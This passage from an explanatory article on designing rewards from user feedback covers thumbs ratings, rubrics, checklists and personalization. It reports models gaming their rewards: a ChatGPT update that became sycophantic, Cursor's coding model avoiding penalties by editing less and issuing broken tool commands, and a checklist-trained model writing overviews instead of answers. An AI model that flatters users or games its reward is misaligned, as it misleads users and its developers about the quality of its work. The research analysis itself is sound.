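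Changes that are harmless individually can cause harm together. Suppose the main reward scores an honest answer 1 point higher than a flattering one, and two new rewards each score the flattering answer 2 points higher. If a developer gives one new reward 20% of the total weight, the honest answer still wins by 0.8 to 0.4. If both get 20%, the flattering answer wins by 0.8 to 0.6. OpenAI did not give the weights of its own rewards and called its explanation an early assessment, so how much thumbs ratings were to blame is unknown.

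The tests before release relied partly on the same kind of feedback. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs ratings, their choices between two answers, and how they used the product. The results were good, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users seemed to like it, a decision it later called wrong. Both the reward and the user test measured whether people liked the answers, so the test was unlikely to reveal sycophancy, and the expert testers' vague comments turned out to be more informative than the overall user results.

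Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, suggests that sycophancy is likely when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answer, which would make it a particular risk of user feedback. Unlike a hired annotator, someone who asks whether to quit a job to sell homemade candles has a stake in hearing that the plan is brilliant.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user tests look good, and to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) reported that the company had changed how it uses feedback, without explaining how, and was improving its measures of usefulness over time. It also said that OpenAI pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, but people can also return to a chatbot because it flatters them.

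### Ratings given too early

A user may rate an answer before finding out whether it was any good. For example, a user might read a wedding toast alone and give it five stars for a joke about a former boyfriend, then change the rating to one star after the joke upsets the bride. Asking for a more detailed rating before the wedding would not have revealed the problem.

An experiment at Microsoft Research shows how far a rating can diverge from the quality of the work. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) asked 297 people to write two professional briefs with an AI assistant, one about a four-day week for city employees and the other about introducing hybrid work at a large company. For the first brief, 153 participants had to plan before the assistant wrote a draft. On-screen panels prompted them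 for their message, readers and desired outcome, then offered choices of structure, approach and points to address. The other 144 used an ordinary chat window beside an editable document.

The planners wrote slightly better briefs, which a judge model scored 0.09 points higher on a scale from 1 to 4 (95% interval 0.02 to 0.16). In a comparison based on human ratings of 107 of the 594 briefs, their advantage on the first task was larger, at 0.44 points. Yet the planners rated the assistant 0.34 points less helpful on a scale from 1 to 5, felt less in control, and reported a higher mental workload (4.7 out of 10, compared with 4.0).

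This is a difference between two groups, each of which used only one version for the first brief, so it doesn't show that the best writers within each group gave the lowest ratings. But a developer choosing between the versions would compare these group averages, and the version that produced worse writing would have the higher one.

The planners' ratings may have been reasonable. They spent an average of 28 minutes on the first brief, compared with 16 for the others, and someone in a hurry might give up a small improvement to save 12 minutes. Other benefits appeared only later. On the second brief, when everyone used the ordinary version, the former planners still scored 0.07 points higher than the others and took about as long. Three days later, 65% of them could recall the topic of their first brief, compared with 46% of the other group, though only 159 of the 297 participants answered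 that survey.

The helpfulness rating already had five levels, so adding more wouldn't have fixed it. Questions about separate aspects were more useful because they showed that the planners felt rushed and found it harder to prompt the assistant and keep track of their ideas. A designer could try to fix those problems without removing the planning. But no question asked at the end of the first task could have measured how well people would write the next brief or what they would remember on Thursday.

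A later check may not find a difference either. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* reports an experiment in which people revised their writing after getting feedback from assistants with different personalities.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) reports average improvements of 0.24 points on a 0-to-5 scale with the most sycophantic assistant and 0.34 with an objective one, but no significant difference in the quality of the final drafts. Flattery may do little harm in a short writing task and more in personal advice, where the user acts on the answer.

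Waiting longer also makes it harder to know which answers a rating refers to. A user who is still using a chatbot a month later may have received hundreds of answers by then. Han and colleagues found that their prediction method worked for several kinds of reaction, but warn that long-term outcomes such as retention can be much harder to model.

### Code that users keep

Programmers give feedback as they work, because a coding tool can record whether they accept, edit or delete each change an assistant suggests. Keeping a change is only one bit of feedback, but it comes from someone who has to use the result. An edit provides more information, as it does with summaries and emails. A chatbot's developers rarely get this much feedback on a wedding toast, since the user may copy it into another document and change it there.

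Cursor, a developer of AI coding tools, has trained its coding model, Composer, using rewards derived from users' responses. Each cycle of computing rewards, training the model, testing it and releasing a new version takes about five hours. In a live comparison, the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These gains are modest, and Cursor describes the signal as noisy enough to need large batches of data.

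The model also learned to avoid bad ratings without writing better code. According to AI Beat (2026), a commentary on Cursor's work, the reward penalized unwanted edits, so the model made far fewer edits and asked more questions. If a kept edit earns 1 point, an unwanted edit loses 2, and a question earns nothing, then an edit is worthwhile only when the user has more than a two-thirds chance of keeping it. On harder tasks, the model scores better by asking a question. If each question lost half a point, the threshold would fall to 50%. daily.dev, which summarizes Cursor's post, adds that the model sometimes issued broken commands to its tools to avoid a negative reward. Cursor noticed both problems through monitoring and corrected them by changing the rewards.

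User behaviour can mislead in other ways. A user may keep code with a security flaw that nobody has noticed, or delete good code because the project has changed. A five-hour training cycle also leaves little time to see whether an edit lasts, and a bug may take months to appear. Automatic tests can catch some of these errors sooner, so behaviour is most useful for judging qualities that tests don't cover, such as whether the change was the one the user wanted.

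### Why users give little detail

Outside coding tools, a developer who wants more than one bit usually has to ask for it. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, interviewed 16 people about how they respond when a chatbot gets something wrong. Many simply repeated the request, started a new conversation or fixed the answer themselves. The researchers identified four barriers to better feedback:

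- The chatbot loses track of the goal, and users get tired of restating it.
- Checking whether an answer is true, or whether the chatbot has followed a correction, takes too much work.
- Users can tell that something is wrong but struggle to put it into words.
- Users give too little information for a useful correction, often because a quick "try again" is easier.

Five of the participants had little experience using chatbots for complex work. Several of them hadn't known they could give feedback.

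Sharma and colleagues then built FeedbackGPT, a chat interface meant to lower these barriers. Users could highlight a passage and comment on it, compare two versions side by side, or open a separate panel where the model asked questions to help them turn a vague complaint into an instruction. Twenty people spent at least 20 minutes on a writing task with FeedbackGPT and at least 20 minutes on another task with ChatGPT. The table shows averages across participants.

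| Measure | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback that refers to the goal | 32% | 58% |
| Feedback that says what to change | 66% | 91% |
| Clearly worded feedback | 78% | 85% |
| Characters per feedback message | 242 | 585 |
| Satisfaction with the result (out of 5) | 3.87 | 3.91 |

The interface made feedback more specific, but the small improvement in clarity could easily be due to chance. Some of the feedback's extra length may come from the software, which attached each highlighted passage to the user's comment. Participants were no more satisfied with their finished texts, and nine of the 20 felt the burden of giving the right feedback still fell on them.

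The experiment shows that people can give much more detail when an interface helps them, but it is weaker evidence that they would choose to. The participants were volunteers recruited through technology companies and universities who had agreed to an hour-long session, and the tasks required them to supply personal information that the model didn't have. They also had an immediate reason to comment, because the model used their feedback to revise the text. The same incentive may explain why complaints and corrections are fairly common in chat logs, while Love reactions, which don't improve the current answer, are so rare.

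### Designing a feedback form

Most products ask for feedback in a separate form. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 popular products with AI features and found that 32 let users give feedback, usually through a thumbs up or down with optional details. The researchers worked with the online marketplace eBay, asking 24 of its staff to evaluate existing forms and then testing a new design with 13 eBay users.

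These users preferred thumbs to a five-star scale. One complained that the stars had "too many shades of gray", and some of the eBay staff also thought five levels would be too precise for the question. But most users liked having a list of possible problems to choose from and a box for comments. People may therefore be more willing to identify a problem than to rate its severity. Frik and colleagues recommend thumbs followed by six to eight optional reasons and a comment box.

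The labels need to be chosen carefully because users and developers may interpret them differently. Some staff couldn't easily distinguish "irrelevant" from "inaccurate". Users took "unsafe" to mean physical danger and tended to select it together with "offensive or inappropriate". They also disagreed about whether a thumbs up or down below an answer applied to that answer or the whole feature, so even binary feedback was ambiguous. If an answer contained both text and a list of products, a thumbs down might refer to either.

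Requiring more detail could leave a developer with less feedback. Frik and colleagues warn that someone who believes the details are compulsory may close the form without submitting the thumbs rating. Some users also doubted that anyone would read their comments or fix the problem. The test doesn't measure how many people would fill in the form in ordinary use, because the researchers gave participants a problem and asked them to report it.

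### Users who don't respond

When only one message in a thousand gets a reaction, the people who react can differ greatly from those who don't. Suppose 20% of users like chatty answers and give a heart to one in 100 of them, while the other 80% like brief answers and give a heart to one in 1,000 of them. If a random mix of users sees a million answers in each style, the chatty answers will get 2,000 hearts and the brief ones 800. A model trained on these hearts would become chattier, even though most users prefer brief answers. Collecting more hearts would not correct this bias, because the ratio would stay the same.

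The studies suggest that ratings are likely to miss people who don't know they can give feedback and people who abandon a failed conversation without saying why. Frik and colleagues found that some products offered no feedback option on their mobile versions and that some feedback forms had accessibility problems. Ratings may also miss the most serious complaints. When some eBay users imagined a harmful answer, they ignored the thumbs buttons and looked for a way to report it or contact customer support. A developer who trains only on thumbs ratings would miss those reports.

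The interface studies are limited too, because their participants can't represent the hundreds of millions of people who use chatbots. The eBay users were 36 to 70 years old and all spoke English well, and most participants in the FeedbackGPT experiment worked or studied at places where people use AI often.

If a developer knew how often each group responds, it could correct the totals. In the example, counting each heart for a brief answer ten times would restore the true split of 20% to 80%. But to learn those response rates, the developer would have to find out what the silent users think, for instance by asking a random sample of them. Some of them won't answer either, and a longer questionnaire will probably get fewer responses.

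## Choosing how finely to model preferences

A developer who has collected detailed feedback still has to decide how much of the detail to model. They can train on one score or several, assume everyone has the same preferences or distinguish between people, and judge all answers by the same criteria or by criteria written for each prompt. Each finer distinction may capture a real difference, but it also leaves less data for estimating each part.

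### One score or several

Suppose a model writes three summaries of ibuprofen's side effects, and raters score each from 1 to 5 on accuracy, completeness and tone. Training usually needs a single number for each summary, so the developer takes a weighted sum of the scores. The last three columns show the total when one aspect has 60% of the weight and the other two have 20% each.

| Summary | Accuracy | Completeness | Tone | Total, mostly accuracy | Total, mostly completeness | Total, mostly tone |
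|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but brief | 5 | 2 | 3 | **4.0** | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Thorough, with mistakes | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3.6 | **4.4** | 4.0 |
| Friendly, with mistakes | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3.4 | 3.4 | **4.2** |

Each summary wins under one set of weights. With equal weights, the thorough one wins despite its mistakes. A developer could estimate the weights from overall ratings, but would also copy the raters' habits, such as overlooking errors in a pleasant answer. The developer could also set a minimum score, such as 4 for accuracy, and reject any summary below it, in which case the correct one wins whatever the weights.

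Weighted sums also tend to favour lopsided answers. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, one answer scores 1 for accuracy and 0 for tone, another scores 0 for accuracy and 1 for tone, and a third scores 0.45 on both. For any weights that add up to 1, at least one of the lopsided answers gets 0.5 or more and beats the balanced one, which gets 0.45.

Scoring more aspects also means that the same labelling budget covers fewer answers. A developer who can pay for 6,000 scores can give 6,000 answers one overall score each, or score 2,000 answers on three aspects, or 400 answers on 15. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of scores, so the error for each aspect would be 1.7 times as large with three aspects as with one overall score, and 3.9 times as large with 15.

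Scoring several aspects reduces the number of answers a rater can cover, but the reduction is smaller for long answers, where reading takes most of the time. If a rater needs 60 seconds to read an answer and 10 seconds for each score, an overall score takes 70 seconds and three aspect scores take 90. The rater can then cover 78% as many answers with three aspects as with an overall score, compared with a third as many if reading took no time.

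### Conflicts between aspects

*STAGE* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained two models on 15 objectives, including accuracy, creativity, candour and ethical compliance. A larger model scored every answer on all 15. In a short trial run, creativity, reasoning quality and sensitivity to numbers improved slowly or erratically, while helpfulness and ethical compliance improved more easily. Training on all 15 at once may therefore let the easier objectives dominate.

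STAGE starts with the hardest objective and adds the others one at a time, without dropping any. It adds the next one when recent scores are close to their best so far, or after a set number of steps. It also gives more weight to an answer's weaker aspects, making the weight for a score r proportional to e^(1−r). In the example above, each lopsided answer would then score 0.27 and the balanced answer would score 0.45.

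The table shows average scores on 16 tests.

| Training | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8 | 52.4 |
| One objective at a time, dropping earlier ones | 6.6 | 23.1 |
| All 15 objectives from the start | 39.3 | 57.6 |
| Objectives added in stages (STAGE) | 44.8 | 62.9 |

Most of STAGE's lead over training on all objectives from the start comes from two tests, both apparently based on OR-Bench, a benchmark for needless refusals. On the other 14 tests, the smaller model averaged 40.3 with STAGE and 40.7 with all objectives from the start. For the larger model, the averages were 60.6 and 59.4. These results, from single runs graded by AI judges, suggest that dropping earlier objectives is harmful but provide little evidence that adding objectives gradually helps across a broad range of tasks.

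A developer can also avoid conflicts by training only on examples without them. When Tong and colleagues kept only pairs consistent on all 15 objectives, fewer than 2,000 remained. If the objectives were independent and ties never occurred, one answer would be better on every objective in a quarter of pairs with three objectives, but in only one pair in 16,384 with 15. Real scores tend to rise and fall together, so more pairs remain.

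In *Less Data, Better Alignment*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) applied a similar filter to single answers. Three AI evaluators scored 54,236 answers from a Mistral model for helpfulness, factuality and conciseness. The researchers kept an answer only if its three scores were close together and were either all at least 7 out of 10 (a good example) or all at most 4 (a bad example). Only 1,871 answers (3.45%) passed, and the researchers trained the model on these with KTO.

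The Mistral model's MT-Bench score rose from 7.41 to 7.50. Training on the same number of random answers lowered it to 7.10, and choosing answers by helpfulness alone lowered it to 7.18. On IFEval, the share of prompts for which the model followed every instruction rose from 52.7% to 57.3%. However, a Llama model's MT-Bench score fell from 7.85 to 7.80. The Mistral model's MT-Bench gain also depended on a fourth evaluator that subtracted at most 0.15 points for flaws. Without that evaluator, the model scored 7.24, lower than before training.

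Mistral's mathematics score fell from 6.45 to 5.70. The researchers suspect that the conciseness evaluator penalized long derivations. This kind of filter doesn't accept a correct derivation as a good example if its conciseness score is low, so it removes many of the cases that could teach a model when one quality matters more than another.

### One taste or many

A developer can model the preferences of everyone together, of groups with similar tastes, or of each person separately. Individual models are most useful where people differ. Suppose 60% of users like brief answers, and a single comparison correctly identifies a user's taste 70% of the time. Writing briefly for everyone suits 60% of users. Giving each user the length they preferred in one comparison suits 70%, and using the length they preferred in most of three comparisons suits 78%.

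Suppose 95% of users want the same thing, such as a correct date for a battle. A developer modeling each person separately would need about 15 comparisons per person to do as well as treating everyone alike. Group models need fewer ratings per person because they pool ratings from similar people, but they miss differences within each group. A system can also start with the preferences of the whole population and adjust as it learns about a user.

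The number of distinct preferences may be manageable. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) asked GPT-4o why each user might have preferred the winning answer in 18,319 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. This produced 4,469 differently worded preferences, which GPT-4o grouped into 230 categories. The researchers kept the 21 categories that appeared in at least 1% of comparisons and report that these cover more than 89% of the data.

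They then used DPO to train two models on the comparisons in each category. A judge model checked new answers against three desirable and three undesirable features, giving a score from −3 to 3. The table shows the change in score after training for eight of the categories. A dash means the researchers reported no significant change.

| Preference | Share of comparisons | Most common topics | Qwen2-7B | Ministral-8B |
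|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 48% | Computing, engineering | – | −0.22 |
| Thoroughness | 39% | Politics, food | – | – |
| Accuracy | 29% | Sports, history | – | – |
| Conciseness | 15% | General knowledge, sports | +0.59 | +0.74 |
| Engagement | 11% | Literature, creativity | +0.53 | +0.58 |
| Innovation | 5% | Literature, creativity | +0.64 | – |
| Following instructions | 3% | Literature, business | −0.21 | – |
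| Humour | 1% | Arts, culture | +0.44 | +0.33 |

Training on comparisons about conciseness made answers about 60% shorter, while training on accuracy had no clear effect. A shortage of data doesn't explain the accuracy result, because humour improved in both models with far fewer comparisons. Half of each category was available for training, about 2,600 comparisons for accuracy and 130 for humour. Vodrahalli and colleagues suggest that their training method, which adjusts a small set of added parameters, is better at changing style than at teaching facts.

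The categories are less certain than they appear from the 89% figure. GPT-4o was prompted for "stylistic" reasons, so it may have overlooked factual ones. In a check with 50 people, participants chose GPT-4o's explanation more than 70% of the time and "other reasons" about 8% of the time, but they too were guessing why someone else had preferred an answer. The study also counts reasons across comparisons without tracking individual users, so it can't show how consistent one person's tastes are.

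The researchers propose describing each user by how much they care about each category, but they didn't test this. What a user cares about may also depend on the topic, which would complicate the approach. Humour was common in discussions of the arts and almost absent from computing, and someone who wants jokes in a wedding toast may not want them in code. A separate weight for each of the 21 preferences in each of the study's 21 topics would mean 441 weights per person, far more than could be estimated from most users' ratings.

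A personal model also has to apply what it learns. In *Towards Natural Personalization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) invented 100 users and tested whether models followed preferences from earlier in a user's conversation history. They tested the same preferences with multiple-choice, true-or-false and open-ended questions. On four-option multiple-choice questions, the models generally scored far above the 25% expected from guessing and differed little from one another. True-or-false scores were closer to the 50% expected from guessing. Open-ended questions separated the models most, with GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini well ahead of the others.

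The researchers suspect that models could pick the right option without knowing the user's preference. If a user dislikes seafood and three of four suggested restaurants specialize in it, a model could pick the fourth simply because it differs from the others. A developer who tests personalization only by asking a model to choose between answers may therefore overestimate how well it personalizes. Scores on open-ended answers also fell as the history grew from 2,000 to 142,000 tokens, and when users hinted at a preference instead of stating it. The users were synthetic and an AI model judged the open-ended answers, so results with real people may differ. Following a preference can also make answers less accurate, as happened in the experiments with personalized mathematics answers.

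### Criteria written for each prompt

UltraFeedback and Fine-Grained RLHF both use the same aspects for every prompt. A rubric, or checklist, instead contains criteria written for one prompt. A judge model decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is usually

reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 otherwise, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. An automatic check of a final answer is the special case with one criterion.

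As *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, a developer can work out a pairwise preference from two answers' rubric scores. A preference alone is not enough to recover the scores. With seven yes-or-no criteria, an answer can have any of 128 patterns of strengths and faults, but a comparison records only which answer won.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes an example question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. A formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 to avoid correcting the problem too quickly. The rubric has two essential criteria (using the formula and recommending the safe dose), three important ones, one optional one and one common mistake to avoid. For one version of their method, the researchers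 set the weights at 1.0 for each essential criterion, 0.7 for each important one, 0.3 for each optional one and 0.9 for each mistake avoided, so the weights in this rubric total 5.3.

These weights can produce a poor ranking. An answer that applies the formula, uses the patient's data correctly and recognizes the severity, but recommends all 780 units at once, would score 2.0 out of 5.3. An answer that recommends 150 units without explanation would score 1.9. *V-Rubrics* (2026), a method for questions about images, avoids this problem with a veto. It combines a score for the final answer with a rubric score, but a confirmed serious mistake cancels both.

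Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10, which worked better than adding up separate verdicts. They used this version to train a 7-billion-parameter model on health questions and tested it on 1,000 other questions from HealthBench, a benchmark that grades answers with rubrics written by doctors.

| Information given to the judge during training | HealthBench score |
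|---|---|
| Question and answer only | 23.9% |
| Reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by AI without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by AI from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Training with the best rubric scored 12 points higher than training with a plain overall score. A reference answer alone accounted for 7.8 of those points, and turning it into a rubric added the other 4.2. HealthBench also grades with rubrics, which gives models trained on them an advantage. In a separate experiment on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the relative gain over a plain overall score was at most 7%, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench. This agrees with other evidence that detailed feedback adds less when a question has one correct answer.

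The choice of criteria mattered more than their weights. Using only the essential criteria lowered the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 34.9%, while removing the importance labels instead raised it slightly, to 38.8%. A fixed list with items such as "response is concise" did worse than rubrics for each question because, according to the researchers, generic criteria miss what a particular question requires.

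*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compares more types of feedback. The researchers generated checklists for 130,000 real requests by having a model write flawed answers and list the ways they could fail. A 72-billion-parameter judge model scored answers on each item from 0 to 100, and programs checked items such as the number of commas. The researchers used the weighted scores to choose the better answer in each pair, then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO.

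InFoBench and FollowBench measure how many of a prompt's requirements an answer meets, while Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval test general usefulness.

| Source of the preference | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 78.1 | 82.6 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| One overall score from the judge | 76.1 | 81.5 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Average of four fixed aspects | 80.0 | 80.8 | 52.8 | 38.7 |
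| Reward model (Skywork) | 82.0 | 79.4 | **55.1** | **41.5** |
| Checklist | **84.1** | **84.4** | 54.6 | 37.1 |

Checklists beat a single overall score from the same judge on all four tests, by 2.9 to 8 points. They were the best option for requests with explicit requirements. For general conversation, the reward model did slightly better on Arena-Hard and much better on AlpacaEval, where even the four fixed aspects beat the checklist. A checklist can capture what a user asked for, but a reward model trained on many comparisons may be better at detecting qualities missing from the list.

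Checklists can also catch obvious failures that an overall score misses. When one user asked for a Spanish translation of a greeting, the judge gave an overall score of 100 to both a good translation and an incoherent mixture of languages. With a checklist, it gave them 95 and 0.

### Gaming and cost

A model can satisfy a checklist without doing the task. In early experiments for the checklist study, the trained model sometimes wrote an overview of the answer a user wanted instead of the answer itself. The researchers then added a requirement to every checklist that the answer address the request directly, without irrelevant information, and in a suitable tone.

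Training on rubrics doesn't always encourage padding, though. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a small experiment on prompts with an average of seven criteria each. The average rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 while answers became a third shorter. The researchers used the same 81 prompts to choose the best version of the model and measure its improvement, so the true gain may be smaller. They also didn't compare the result with training on an overall score.

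Rubrics replace some human work with computation. In the checklist study, the judge scored each item 25 times, which took 92 hours on a machine with eight high-end graphics processors. Scoring each item five times took 40 hours and gave similar results on two of the three instruction-following tests, but less consistent gains on the third, FollowBench.

*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) reduces the work of judging answers by choosing which criteria to judge. It borrows a method from exam design, where a question that nearly everyone answers correctly reveals little about ability. A small network predicts from each criterion's text how difficult it is and how well it separates good answers from bad ones. Using these predictions to weight the criteria raised the average score on four rubric datasets by 1.7 points over ordinary GRPO. When the system judged only half of the criteria,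 its average was within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO with all of them.

### When the list leaves out what matters

Detailed feedback can make a reward model worse if it covers the wrong aspects. *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested this on about 5,000 generated images that people had rated from 1 to 4. One reward model learned to predict the average rating directly. Another first predicted up to 12 attributes, such as whether an image was bright, funny or faithful to the prompt, then combined them into an overall score.

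The direct model predicted people's ratings better, even when both models learned from the same number of images. Its advantage was larger for a fixed budget, because it needed only one label per image, while the attribute model needed up to 12. The gap disappeared when each model selected the images it scored highest from newly generated ones. People preferred the direct model's choice 25.6% of the time and the attribute model's choice 24.9%, and were unsure in the remaining cases.

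They were even less certain about some of the attributes. When comparing the images on one attribute at a time, they were unsure which was more distorted 31% of the time, which was more disturbing 83% of the time, and which was funnier 99% of the time. The overall question took 53 seconds, while the eight attribute questions took 186 seconds in total, and much of that time produced no usable preference.

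The researchers then created an artificial target that depended only on whether an image was photorealistic, visually compelling or chaotic. A model trained on those three attributes now beat the direct model. Adding irrelevant attributes made little difference, but using only irrelevant ones made the predictions much worse.

The second experiment shows that a model that must calculate its overall score from listed attributes can't account for anything the list leaves out. For the wedding toast, scores for warmth, humour and length can't show that a name in the joke upsets the bride. An overall rating at least gives the model a chance to learn from such reactions.

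Collins and colleagues list two other possible causes of the first experiment's results. An AI model supplied the attribute labels, and its labels for what is captivating may differ from people's. The reward model also combined the attributes with a simple weighted sum, which can't represent a rule such as "a distorted image is bad however bright it is". Better labels or a more flexible model might have reversed the result, so the study cautions against assuming that detail helps but doesn't show that it can't.

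### Comparing the options

The table summarizes the trade-offs. Some entries are inferences from the experiments, since no study has compared all five approaches on the same tasks.

| Approach | Detail gained | Labels needed | Rater agreement | Risk of gaming the score | Suitable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score | No reason for the score | One per answer | Moderate, and lower where tastes differ | High, because a pleasant style can hide errors | Short answers and general conversation |
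| Fixed aspects | Strengths and faults on each aspect | One per aspect, though raters read each answer only once | Varies, with many unsure raters on vague or irrelevant aspects | Moderate, depending on the weights | Long answers where the same qualities always matter |
| Criteria for each prompt | What the particular request requires | A new list for each prompt, which AI can write and apply | Probably higher for concrete criteria than for matters of taste | Moderate, because an answer can meet the list without doing the task | Expert questions and instructions with many requirements |
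| Only examples on which evaluators agree | Clear cases, but little about conflicts | Many, because the filter may discard over 95% | High by design | Moderate, because evaluators can share a bias | General instructions, but not long derivations |
| Group or individual models | Differences between people | Several per person, or many per group | Less important between people, but each person must be consistent | High if the model pleases the user at the expense of accuracy | Tone, length and humour in open-ended writing |
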